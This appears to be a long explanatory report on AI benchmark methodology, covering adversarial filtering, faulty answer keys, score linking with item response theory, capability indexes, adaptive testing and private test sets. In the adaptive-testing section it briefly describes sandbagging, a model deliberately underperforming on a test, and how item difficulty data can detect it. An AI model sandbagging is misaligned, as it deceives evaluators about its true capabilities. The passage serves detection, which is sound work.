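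Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, at launch on 1 September. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. The test had 97 points of headroom but couldn't rank these four models, because they all failed every problem. GPT-6 Astra's lead rests on only two problems, though repeated attempts make luck a less likely explanation, since it solved one six times out of six and the other four times out of four. With larger budgets and more attempts, it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

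Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. The figure of 17 shows how fast a set of open problems can shrink, but it is not a benchmark score, because it includes solutions from anyone, at any cost and with any amount of human help. Published solutions may enter the training data of later models, and Epoch AI's remedy is to compare those models only on the problems that were still open when their training data ended. That would leave 51 problems for a model trained on data up to the end of October.

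### Rewarding different mistakes

Adversarial filtering is unfair to the model used as the filter. Suppose models A and B are equally good. On a pool of 1,000 items, each fails 200, including 120 that both fail. A benchmark maker who uses A as the filter keeps the 200 items that A fails. On the new test, A scores 0%, while B passes the 80 items that only A fails and scores 40%. If the maker had used B as the filter, the scores would be reversed.

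In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that this gives developers a bad incentive. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer mistakes than the filter model, or just by making different ones, since the test leaves out the items that would reveal those. A developer could even aim for different mistakes, say by avoiding the data the filter model was trained on, without making the model any better.

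In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on four existing language tests, making 18 filtered versions of each, one per model. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many weak classifiers on the filter model's internal representations of the items, each on a different random sample of training items. It removes the test items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few easy ones are left. They then ran all 18 models on every filtered version.

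The filtered tests were harder. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when it had been used to filter the test, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model had done the filtering. Phang and colleagues explain part of this by noting that if all models score between 35% and 45%, a handful of items can move a model by several places. These models were small by today's standards, and each was trained separately for the task, so the size of the effect may be different for current systems. The mechanism should still apply, since it only requires two models that fail on different items.

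Keeping only the questions that fool a model can put that model at a disadvantage even without automatic filtering. For a related test, ANLI, people wrote questions by hand while a model tried to answer them, and kept the ones that fooled it. In the two rounds that used RoBERTa-Large, most other models later scored around chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance.

Filtering with several models can keep the test fair among those models, but not between them and other models. In the example, a maker could keep every item that A or B fails. That leaves 280 items, of which each model passes 80, so both score 29%. The CritPt subset was chosen in a similar way, keeping a problem if any of the seven models failed it even once. Now suppose a third model, C, is exactly as good as A and B and also fails 200 of the 1,000 items, 150 of them among the 280. C scores 46%, because its other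 50 failures are no longer in the test. Anyone who compares two models on CritPt should therefore check whether both were among the seven.

Phang and colleagues mention filtering with several models as a possible improvement, and note that it costs more. They also recommend against judging such a test's difficulty by the scores of the models used to filter it. This advice matters most in the first months after release, when those models are still in use. Later comparisons are between newer models that weren't used for filtering, though a filter model's successor may still be penalized somewhat if it shares that model's weaknesses.

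### How filtering collects faulty items

Because correct answers to an item with a wrong key count as failures, a filter that keeps what models fail will keep nearly all the wrong keys, while it throws out most of the sound items. Let e be the share of faulty items in the original pool and s the share of sound items that survive the filter. If every faulty item survives, the faulty share of the new test is

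e / (e + s(1 − e))

For a pool with 5% faulty items, this gives:

| Sound items that survive | Faulty share of the filtered test |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 51% |

Better filter models remove more of the sound items, so faulty items make up a larger share of what remains. A maker who filters the same pool again every year with the newest models will end up with a test made up largely of faulty items. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this danger for SMART filtering. They tried to detect wrong labels automatically, without satisfactory results, and warn that the share of such labels may rise.

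MMLU-Pro offers a rough check on the formula. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU are faulty. If all of them had survived the first filter, they would have made up about 11% of the 8,051 questions that remained. Expert reviewers found that about 9% of the remaining questions had wrong answers or were unusable. The share of faulty questions did rise, but the agreement with the formula is only approximate because the two counts define a fault slightly differently.

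For HLE, the formula suggests that submitters need not have been especially careless. If the models could answer four-fifths of the sound submissions, an error rate of 4% among all submissions would have been enough to produce the 18% that Scale AI later found. The actual rate among submissions was probably higher, since human reviewers will have caught some errors.

Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in items whose labels were merely disputed. Five people had labelled each item in MNLI and a similar test, SNLI, and the tests included only items on which at least three agreed. The stronger the model used to filter the items, the less the labellers agreed on those that remained. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering with several models would not help, because all 18 filter models showed this tendency. They suggest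 collecting more labels for the disputed items and asking models to predict how opinions divide, which seems reasonable for questions about the meaning of a sentence but would make little sense for a physics problem.

For questions with one right answer, it is better to have experts review the items that remain after filtering. This can work. When annotators examined 120 of GPT-4o's errors on the finished MMLU-Pro, they attributed only 2% to mistakes in the test. Reviewing after filtering also takes less time than reviewing before it, because the experts don't check items that the filter will discard. But models are little help in checking questions they fail, so reviewers of a test like HLE may need nearly as much expertise as the people who wrote the questions.

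### From common skills to rare ones

The third distortion would remain even if every answer key were right and the filter favoured no model. Models improve faster on some topics than on others, so removing the questions they can answer changes the mix of topics in the test. When Wang and colleagues dropped the easy questions from MMLU, they removed 60% of the business questions and 57% of the history questions, but only 16% of the mathematics questions. The new questions they added shifted the balance further in the same direction. Mathematics grew from under 8% of the test to 11%, and history shrank from almost 7% to at most 3.4%. SMART filtering removed 73% of MMLU's questions on high-school government and politics, but only 4% of those on abstract algebra.

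Wang and colleagues designed MMLU-Pro partly to change what the test measured, because they thought MMLU tested too much recall and too little reasoning. They have some evidence that they succeeded. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before answering, it gained 1.5 points on MMLU and 19 points on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is therefore not just a stricter measure of what MMLU measured. A model can improve on one without improving on the other, and GPT-4o's scores of 88.7% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro are not two measurements of the same ability.

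Kazemi and colleagues replaced the tasks in BIG-Bench one for one when they made BIG-Bench Extra Hard, to preserve the range of the earlier benchmark. This guards against losing whole areas, which a filter that works item by item does not. But the ability tested within each area may not have stayed the same. In the old bracket task, the model had to close a sequence of open brackets correctly. In the new one, it is shown a worked solution and has to find the first step that contains a mistake. Finding an error in someone else's reasoning is a different skill, and a model might be good at one and poor at the other. Many of the new tasks also add long texts or irrelevant details, so a low score may come from trouble with length rather than with the reasoning the task is named for.

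HLE's filter tends to select for rare knowledge, because an easy way to defeat a model is to ask about a fact that few documents mention, even if the question requires little reasoning. On HLE-Diamond, the cleaned version, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4 points overall, but the two tie on the reasoning half, and the entire lead comes from an 8-point advantage on the knowledge half. Someone who chose Opus 5.5 for its overall score, believing that it reasons better, would have misread the result. Publishing separate scores for the two halves prevents this mistake and takes no extra work.

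Even FrontierMath Erdős, which no one filtered against a particular model, measures both mathematical ability and the ability to write proofs in Lean. A model may find a correct argument and still fail because it can't write it in Lean within the budget, so a low score may considerably understate its mathematical ability. After an OpenAI model resolved a well-known Erdős problem on distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive an established theorem that the Lean library lacked. The benchmark's topics are also narrow. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea about them might settle several problems at once.

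Bowman and Dahl oppose adversarial filtering for general benchmarks because it loses coverage. A filter can remove the questions that test a required skill simply because the filter model already has that skill, and the benchmark will then fail to show when a later model lacks it. SMART filtering partly addresses this by keeping a tenth of the easy questions. Bowman and Dahl would instead keep the full range of items, have people check them more thoroughly, and make the test much harder, much larger or both. They would leave attempts to fool models to separate competitions, which compare how hard it is to find valid questions that each system fails. Their approach protects validity best, but it needs a great many added items if most of those are easy. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%, although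 both improvements remove one error in twenty.

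## How can scores be compared after the items change?

Suppose a model scored 90% on a benchmark. The makers then replaced the solved items with harder ones, and a newer model scored 60%. These percentages don't show whether the newer model is better, because each depends on the items as much as on the model.

The *Rasch model* is the item response formula with the discrimination of every item set to 1. Under this formula, an older AI model that scores 90% on the old items has an ability 2.2 units above their difficulty, and a newer one that scores 60% on the new items has an ability 0.4 units above theirs. The newer model is therefore 0.8 units weaker if the new items are 1 unit harder than the old ones, but 1.2 units stronger if they are 3 units harder.

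Exam boards face the same problem whenever they write a new test. They solve it by *linking*, which means placing scores from the old and new tests on one scale. To do this, they either give both tests to some of the same people or put some of the same questions in both.

An evaluator can run several models on both the old and new versions, since models don't learn from the first test or tire during the second, as students do. But only models with mid-range scores on both versions help much. If a model solved the old version, its score shows only that the items were easy for it, and a model that scored poorly on the old version may fail nearly every new item. The bigger the jump in difficulty, the fewer models score in the middle range on both.

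### Anchor items

The other method is to keep some old items in the new version. Test makers call these *anchor items*. Suppose there are 20 of them, and an evaluator fits the Rasch model to each version separately. The fit determines only the distances between values, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point for each scale, and uses the average difficulty of the items that appear only in that version. The anchors have an average difficulty of 1.0 on the old scale and −0.2 on the new one.

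They are the same 20 items, so the difference can only come from the two zero points:

shift = 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2

Adding 1.2 to every value on the new scale converts it to the old scale, so an ability of 0.8 becomes 2.0. On either scale, the model's ability is 1.0 above the average difficulty of the anchor items, so its chance of passing an item of that difficulty is still 73%.

The same shift can be used to convert percentage scores between versions. If the items within each version are about equally hard, a model with an ability of 2.0 passes 88% of the old version's own items and 69% of the new version's. A score of 69% on the new items therefore represents the same ability as 88% on the old ones.

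The shift is an estimate, and any error in it moves every converted score in the same direction. If the shifts of individual anchors have a standard deviation of 0.45, the average shift of 20 anchors has a standard error of 0.1. Adding items to the new version reduces this error only if they are anchors.

### When the anchors leak

Anchors are the oldest items in the new version, so they have had the most time to leak. Suppose the newer models saw the anchors in training and pass them more often, which makes the anchors look 0.5 units easier. Their average difficulty on the new scale falls to −0.7, so the shift becomes 1.0 − (−0.7) = 1.7. A model with an ability of 0.8 on the new scale is then placed at 2.5 on the old scale instead of 2.0. Every linked ability is 0.5 too high, even for a model that never saw the anchors. The ranking of the new models doesn't change, so a leaderboard would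 look normal even though it overstated progress since the old version.

An evaluator can catch a partial leak by comparing the anchors with one another. If 5 of the 20 have leaked and look 2 units easier, the average shift is again off by 0.5, but those five anchors shift by 3.2 and the other 15 by 1.2. The evaluator can drop the five or use the median shift. If all 20 have leaked to the same degree, they all shift by the same amount, so this check finds nothing. Running a few older models, trained before the leak, on both versions would give the evaluator a second link to compare with the first.

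The distances between models on a scale can change even when their ranking barely does. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast AI prices fall after adjusting for improvements in the models, which Zhu measured by fitting a response model to 4,605 benchmark scores. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, with an agreement of 0.998 out of 1, but it changed the distances between them enough to move the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points. A stable ranking, which benchmark makers often cite as evidence that contamination did little harm, is therefore not enough for anyone who uses the distances, for instance to measure the speed of progress.

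### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks have no items in common, but many of the same models have taken them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this overlap to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their formula resembles the one for single items, with a whole benchmark in place of the item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

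Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers found the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared through a chain of other models and benchmarks.

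The slope matters because the same improvement in capability can add a few points on one benchmark and many on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's current scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

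On the original scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. No single benchmark could have shown that trend, because early models score zero on the hard tests and later ones score nearly 100% on the easy ones. Linking thus gives saturated benchmarks a second use. WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, can't rank today's models, but its results still show how far those models are from older ones.

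Ho and colleagues checked the scale against an outside measure, METR's time horizons. A line fitted to about 60% of the models predicted the horizons of the rest well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). The median R² was 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data for the same test. This is good evidence that the scale captures more than skill at particular tests. The researchers also found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That finding is weaker because their detection method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on simulated data with no acceleration.

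The scale is least reliable at its upper end. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them. When every model scores close to zero, it's impossible to tell from the data whether a test is hard or extremely hard. Wrong answer keys cause a similar error, since the formula assumes a perfect model can score 100%. The first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 had a ceiling of about 57%, so the score of a model that solved every sound problem would have implied a capability only slightly above the benchmark's difficulty.

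### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a continually updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two choices set the scale for every other score. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, and this one puts Fable 5.2 further ahead of GPT-5 (24 points) than GPT-5 is of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 points).

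The index now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible scores for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty as a reason for the change. The two reference models have fixed scores with no uncertainty, so the range for any other model describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, so an old model's score can move by a few points even if nobody has retested it. Comparisons between models should therefore use scores from the same release of the index.

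Under this method's formula, only an infinitely capable model would be expected to score 100%, so Epoch AI replaces a score of 100% with 99.9% before fitting. The data can't determine which replacement is right. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would correspond to 22 points. The index itself changes by less than this 11-point difference because a model's estimate also depends on its other scores, but the choice still matters, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

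Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly everything would get no index value until it had scores on some harder benchmarks. The index has no upper limit, but it can't measure ability beyond the range its benchmarks cover.

Two indexes that use the same formula may still not be comparable. Anthropic runs its own copy of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that the internal and public results overlap too little to compare their scores directly.

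### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests that it replaces as they saturate. With version 5, in October 2026, the lead of the best model over the best open-weights model (one whose developer lets anyone download it) grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap is to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the firm counted as open-weights although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis wrote that open-weights models "fall further behind in v5". They may have lost ground, or the gap may have grown because the tests changed.

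The new tests evidently spread models out more. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points to 20, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's grew from 20 to 29. If the new tests stretched every gap by the same factor, a 3-point lead would have become 4 to 6 points. The rest of the 12 points probably comes from the choice of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, against 68% for the leader, but had the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. The new tests may well have exposed a real weakness that already existed before October.

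The new version also made it harder to keep a long record. Globaia, a website with a chart of leading models since 2023, switched from the Intelligence Index to Epoch AI's index because version 5 had new scores for only the newest models.

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index alongside version 5 to fill this gap, and describes it as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. Like Epoch AI's index, it uses item response theory, but the two differ mainly in their data. Epoch AI combines its own test results with scores from other sources, which may have tested models with different tools or instructions on the same benchmark. *AI Trends* says that the Progress Index covers Artificial Analysis' own evaluations, and *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that the firm tests all models under identical conditions. This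 should remove some noise. But the index depends on one firm's choice of tests, and its link across versions is limited by the overlap between the models that took the old tests and those that took the new ones.

### Item banks and adaptive tests

Once many items are on one scale, two models can be compared without answering the same ones. An *item bank* is a pool of items whose difficulties evaluators have estimated from earlier models' answers. In an *adaptive test*, software selects items from the bank separately for each model. It starts with an item of medium difficulty, estimates the model's ability from the answer, and picks the unused item that would provide the most information at that estimate. It updates the estimate after each answer and continues until the estimate's standard error is small enough.

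Under the Rasch model, the most informative item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the AI model's estimated ability. For an AI model with an ability of 2.0, an item with a difficulty of 2.0 provides 0.25 units of information, more than twice the 0.10 units from an item of average difficulty (0).

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, built this method into HELM, Stanford's public framework for running benchmarks. Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS, two other adaptive systems for language models, choose items on the same principle. Truong and colleagues note that the Rasch model ranks models the same way as a plain average when every model answers every item. On Civil Comments, a set of online comments, the two measures had a correlation of 0.99. The Rasch model improves on the average only when models answer different items, because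 the average would then favor models that got easier ones.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several of their safety benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. If each of the ten items has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty that exactly matches the model's ability, the standard error is about 0.6 units, which is too large to separate models of similar ability. With a discrimination of 3, it falls to about 0.2. A short test therefore needs items that discriminate sharply, and it is better suited to placing a model roughly than to comparing the two best models.

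A short test is also more vulnerable to leaks. Suppose a model would pass each of ten items half the time, but it has seen the answers to two of them. It will pass six items on average instead of five, and its estimated ability will rise by 0.4 units. Two leaked items in a test of 500 would make almost no difference. The risk is greatest for the strongest models. Their abilities are close together, so the software will keep choosing the same few hard items for them, and each use is another chance for those items to leak. Exam boards therefore limit how often any one question may appear.

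Adaptive testing makes a benchmark cheaper to run, but it can't add headroom, because a model that passes the hardest items in the bank has no more informative items left to take. The bank can also help evaluators detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that item response theory could detect simple cases. Once evaluators know how hard each item is, they can spot a model that fails easy items while passing harder ones.

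### How many abilities does a test measure?

All these methods place models on a single line, which can't represent each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, which found that two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in scores. The first was general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was being good at code but poor at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field.

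Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, propose a way to measure how many dimensions a benchmark has. They make a table of which models passed which items and subtract each item's average pass rate, so that what remains is how the models differ. A standard decomposition then splits these differences into independent patterns. If pattern i accounts for a share λᵢ of the variation, the *effective dimensionality* is

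ED = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

If one pattern accounts for everything, ED is 1. Two equal patterns give 2, and shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give about 1.5.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of open models on six tests, had an ED of only 1.7. Two of the tests, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, gave nearly identical rankings, so averaging all six counted much the same thing twice. The small remaining differences between tests were still enough that the leader changed 38% of the time when Sha and Zhao weighted the tests at random. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 in mathematics.

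Other benchmarks appear broader. SWE-bench Verified had an ED of 7.9, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, had an ED of 29. These figures are upper bounds because scoring each item as either right or wrong inflates them. Correcting for this roughly halves them, and only eight or nine of BigCodeBench's dimensions were distinguishable from chance. A benchmark's category labels are also a poor guide to its breadth. A leaderboard for function calling, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, lists 20 categories but had an ED of 1.5.

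The result also depends on which models are in the table. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, had a correlation of about 0.5 with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. Large models beat small ones at nearly everything, so a single score describes a group of mixed sizes well. Among more similar models, overall ability varies less and their specialities matter more. A linked scale is therefore more trustworthy for comparing models released years apart than for ranking the current leaders, which is what most leaderboard readers want to do.

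Single items can also violate an assumption of the usual item response formulas, that a more able model always has a better chance of passing an item. Hu and colleagues tested this assumption by ranking six models from weakest to strongest and asking each one every question 20 times. They flagged an item when stronger models did worse on it by more than chance would explain. If the assumption held for every item, they should have flagged at most about 5%. They flagged 4–8% on MATH, depending on the set of models, but 48–58% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Some flagged items turned out to have faulty content or scoring, so those failures call for repairs to the test rather than a better formula.

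Here too, the choice of models affected the results. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Hu and colleagues flagged 4% of the items when they used six models from one family and 28% when they used models from several developers. All the models were fairly small, and frontier models may behave differently. Still, an item bank calibrated on one developer's models may work poorly for another's.

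One remedy is to build a separate scale for each ability. Epoch AI has linked several mathematics benchmarks question by question, including FrontierMath and an easier set of competition problems. Linking individual questions also fixes a flaw that Ho and colleagues admit in their method, which is that splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence. Another remedy is to give each model several ability values. *BenchMIRT*, from the research institute Ai2, examines benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure. Safety tests seem to need more than one value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A single score would let a model offset false answers by refusing more often.

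An old version of a benchmark can be linked to a new one only if both measure the same ability. When they don't, as with MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the link can depend on whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. If all the items in each test are treated as equally hard, applying the Rasch formula to GPT-4o's scores puts MMLU-Pro 1.1 units above MMLU in difficulty with written reasoning, but 1.8 units above it with direct answers. A wider choice of linking models wouldn't show which figure to use.

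## What does a private test set protect against?

Once models have seen anchor items in training, those items no longer link two tests reliably. Evaluators can guard against this with a *private* or *hidden* test set, whose items they withhold from model developers and use only for scoring.

Keeping a test set private guards against inflated scores, but it doesn't create headroom, or room for scores to rise, because hiding a question doesn't make it harder. Nearly all the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 are unpublished, and GPT-6 Astra still scored 98%. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model also scored 99.9% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test released earlier in 2026. It scored only 62.7% on the same puzzles with ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. The higher score came from a harness that preserved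 the model's reasoning between requests, so 37 points of the apparent headroom depended on the harness rather than on secrecy.

### How items reach a model

| Route | Does keeping the items private close it? |
|---|---|
| Developers copy web pages and code into training data | Yes, as long as the items stay unpublished |
| Training data contains paraphrases or close variants | Yes for rewrites of the hidden items, no for new material in the same style |
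| Developers log the questions that evaluators send to their models | No, unless the evaluator runs the model on its own machines |
| Contractors who wrote or checked the items pass on what they know | Only as far as they keep to their agreements |
| The model searches the web during the test | It hides the question and the key, but not other pages that contain the answer |

Developers often try to keep test questions out of their training data by deleting texts that share long runs of words with a known test, but this filter can miss paraphrases. Keeping the questions private is more reliable, since nobody can copy or paraphrase a question they haven't seen. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried a legal deterrent for the public part of their programming test, *SWE-Bench Pro*. They took code only from projects under *copyleft* licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on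 the code to publish that software on the same terms. They expect companies to keep such code out of their training data, but nothing physically prevents a company from using it.

Logging is harder to prevent. A commercial model runs on its developer's servers, so an evaluator has to send every question there in full, and the servers can store them all. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, contrast this with school exams, where candidates soon forget most of what they read.

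ARC Prize has two hidden sets for ARC-AGI-2, its test of grid puzzles. It sends the 120 *semi-private* tasks to commercial models and accepts some risk of a leak. The 120 *private* tasks never leave its control. Competitors submit their whole system, which runs without internet access on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours. This closes the logging and search routes, but it also excludes the strongest models, whose scores people most want to know, because their developers don't hand them over. The time limit also constrains models that anyone can download. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that Qwen3.8-27B can generate about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) per puzzle in the time allowed, which is enough for one long attempt but not for the two that the rules permit.

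Contractors can also give a model an advantage on a private test without revealing any of its questions. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and sells training data to model developers. Truong and colleagues warn that tasks in the leaderboards and the training data may follow similar patterns. A client's model would then have trained on near equivalents of the hidden questions, even if everyone kept those questions secret.

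Web search can't find an unpublished question, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives this as a reason for allowing search on that test. But search may still find the answer in the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI reports that the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed. Such a shortcut inflates the score if the test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, but not if it is meant to measure research, which includes finding relevant papers. For the open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI replaces the internet with an offline collection of papers.

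### Hiding answers, questions or weights

An evaluator can publish the questions and hide only the answers. This stops a model from memorising the official answers, but a developer can still pay experts to solve the questions, or run its best model on each question many times and train on the most common answer. Hiding the answers therefore protects a test of research mathematics much better than a test of school arithmetic, because each research problem may take a specialist days to solve.

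Hiding the questions as well as the answers prevents this, though a developer may still tune a model to a hidden set using the scores it gets back. Artificial Analysis states that 60% of its Intelligence Index is now based on "private test sets or held-out answers". That figure combines the two levels of secrecy, so it doesn't show how much of the index has hidden questions.

Third, an evaluator can hide the weighting, meaning how much each part of the test counts towards the final score. Suppose an index combines coding and mathematics, and a developer has enough staff time to raise its scores by a total of 10 points, split however it likes. If the published weights are 70% for coding and 30% for mathematics, the developer gains most by putting all its effort into coding, which raises its index score by 7. Now suppose the evaluator announces that it will toss a coin to choose between these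 weights and their reverse. Putting everything into coding would then raise the index by either 7 or 3, while an even split would raise it by 5 in both cases, so a developer that dislikes risk will split its effort.

Truong and colleagues cite an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which a scheme with hidden weights can beat every transparent one. This result holds only if the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the evaluator which part of the test it can most easily improve on. Truong and colleagues also cite work in which secrecy makes an assessment less accurate because the evaluator doesn't know what developers believe about the hidden rule. Hidden weights don't protect against leaked items, because a model that has memorised the mathematics questions scores higher under any weighting that counts mathematics.

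### GSM1k: a private copy of a public test

The best-known measurement of how much a public test had inflated scores is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The test was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers commissioned a private counterpart, GSM1k, to see which models did worse on fresh problems.

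Annotators at Scale AI saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without using language models. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The researchers then dropped another 170, leaving 1,205, so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, because models tend to do worse with large numbers.

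They checked in three ways whether the two sets were equally hard:

- Annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, and were paid for spotting the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 on GSM8K and 4.4 on GSM1k, so the new set may have been slightly easier.
- Two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predated GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

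The last check is the most directly relevant to models, but both models tested were weak at arithmetic, so it provides little evidence about whether the harder problems matched.

The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, whatever its size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a milder version of this pattern. The leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

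Zhang and colleagues relied on model families because a single model's drop is hard to interpret. On two sets of 1,200 problems each, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. An 8-point drop is about five standard errors, but a 2-point drop could easily be chance. If many models from the same developer each drop by a few points, chance is an unlikely explanation.

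The best models may have held up because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were able enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have protected only its largest model from leaks. Even models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

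Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drop. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to the text of GSM8K's test questions, which tends to be higher for text the model has seen in training. This measure had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the test questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on the steps of machine-generated solutions, which may have taught it GSM8K's typical chains of reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

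GSM1k also shows that keeping a test set private does little to prevent saturation. By June 2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, and leading models did about as well on GSM1k, so the private set was nearly saturated from the start. Zhang and colleagues had expected this and promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open models with different origins reached 95%, because by then the problems would be too easy to be worth keeping private.

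### When does a gap show a leak?

A lower score on a private set has two possible causes, a leak of the public set or harder items in the private one:

public score − private score = difference in difficulty + inflation of the public score

Suppose a model scores 80% on the public set and 70% on the private one. An older model, trained before the public set existed, can help explain the 10-point gap. If it scores 60% and 59%, the sets are about equally hard, and roughly 9 points of the newer model's gap need another explanation, such as a leak. If it scores 60% and 50%, the private set is harder, and that explains the gap. The calculation is rough because harder items don't lower every model's score by the same amount.

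On the first version of ARC-AGI, part of any drop in score from public to private sets may come from harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) acknowledges anecdotal evidence that the evaluation sets were not equally hard for people, which made scores difficult to compare across them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on ARC-AGI puzzles, found drops of 10–20% from public to private sets. Only 13 of the 66 papers it covers reported both scores, so the survey suggests that the true drops are larger.

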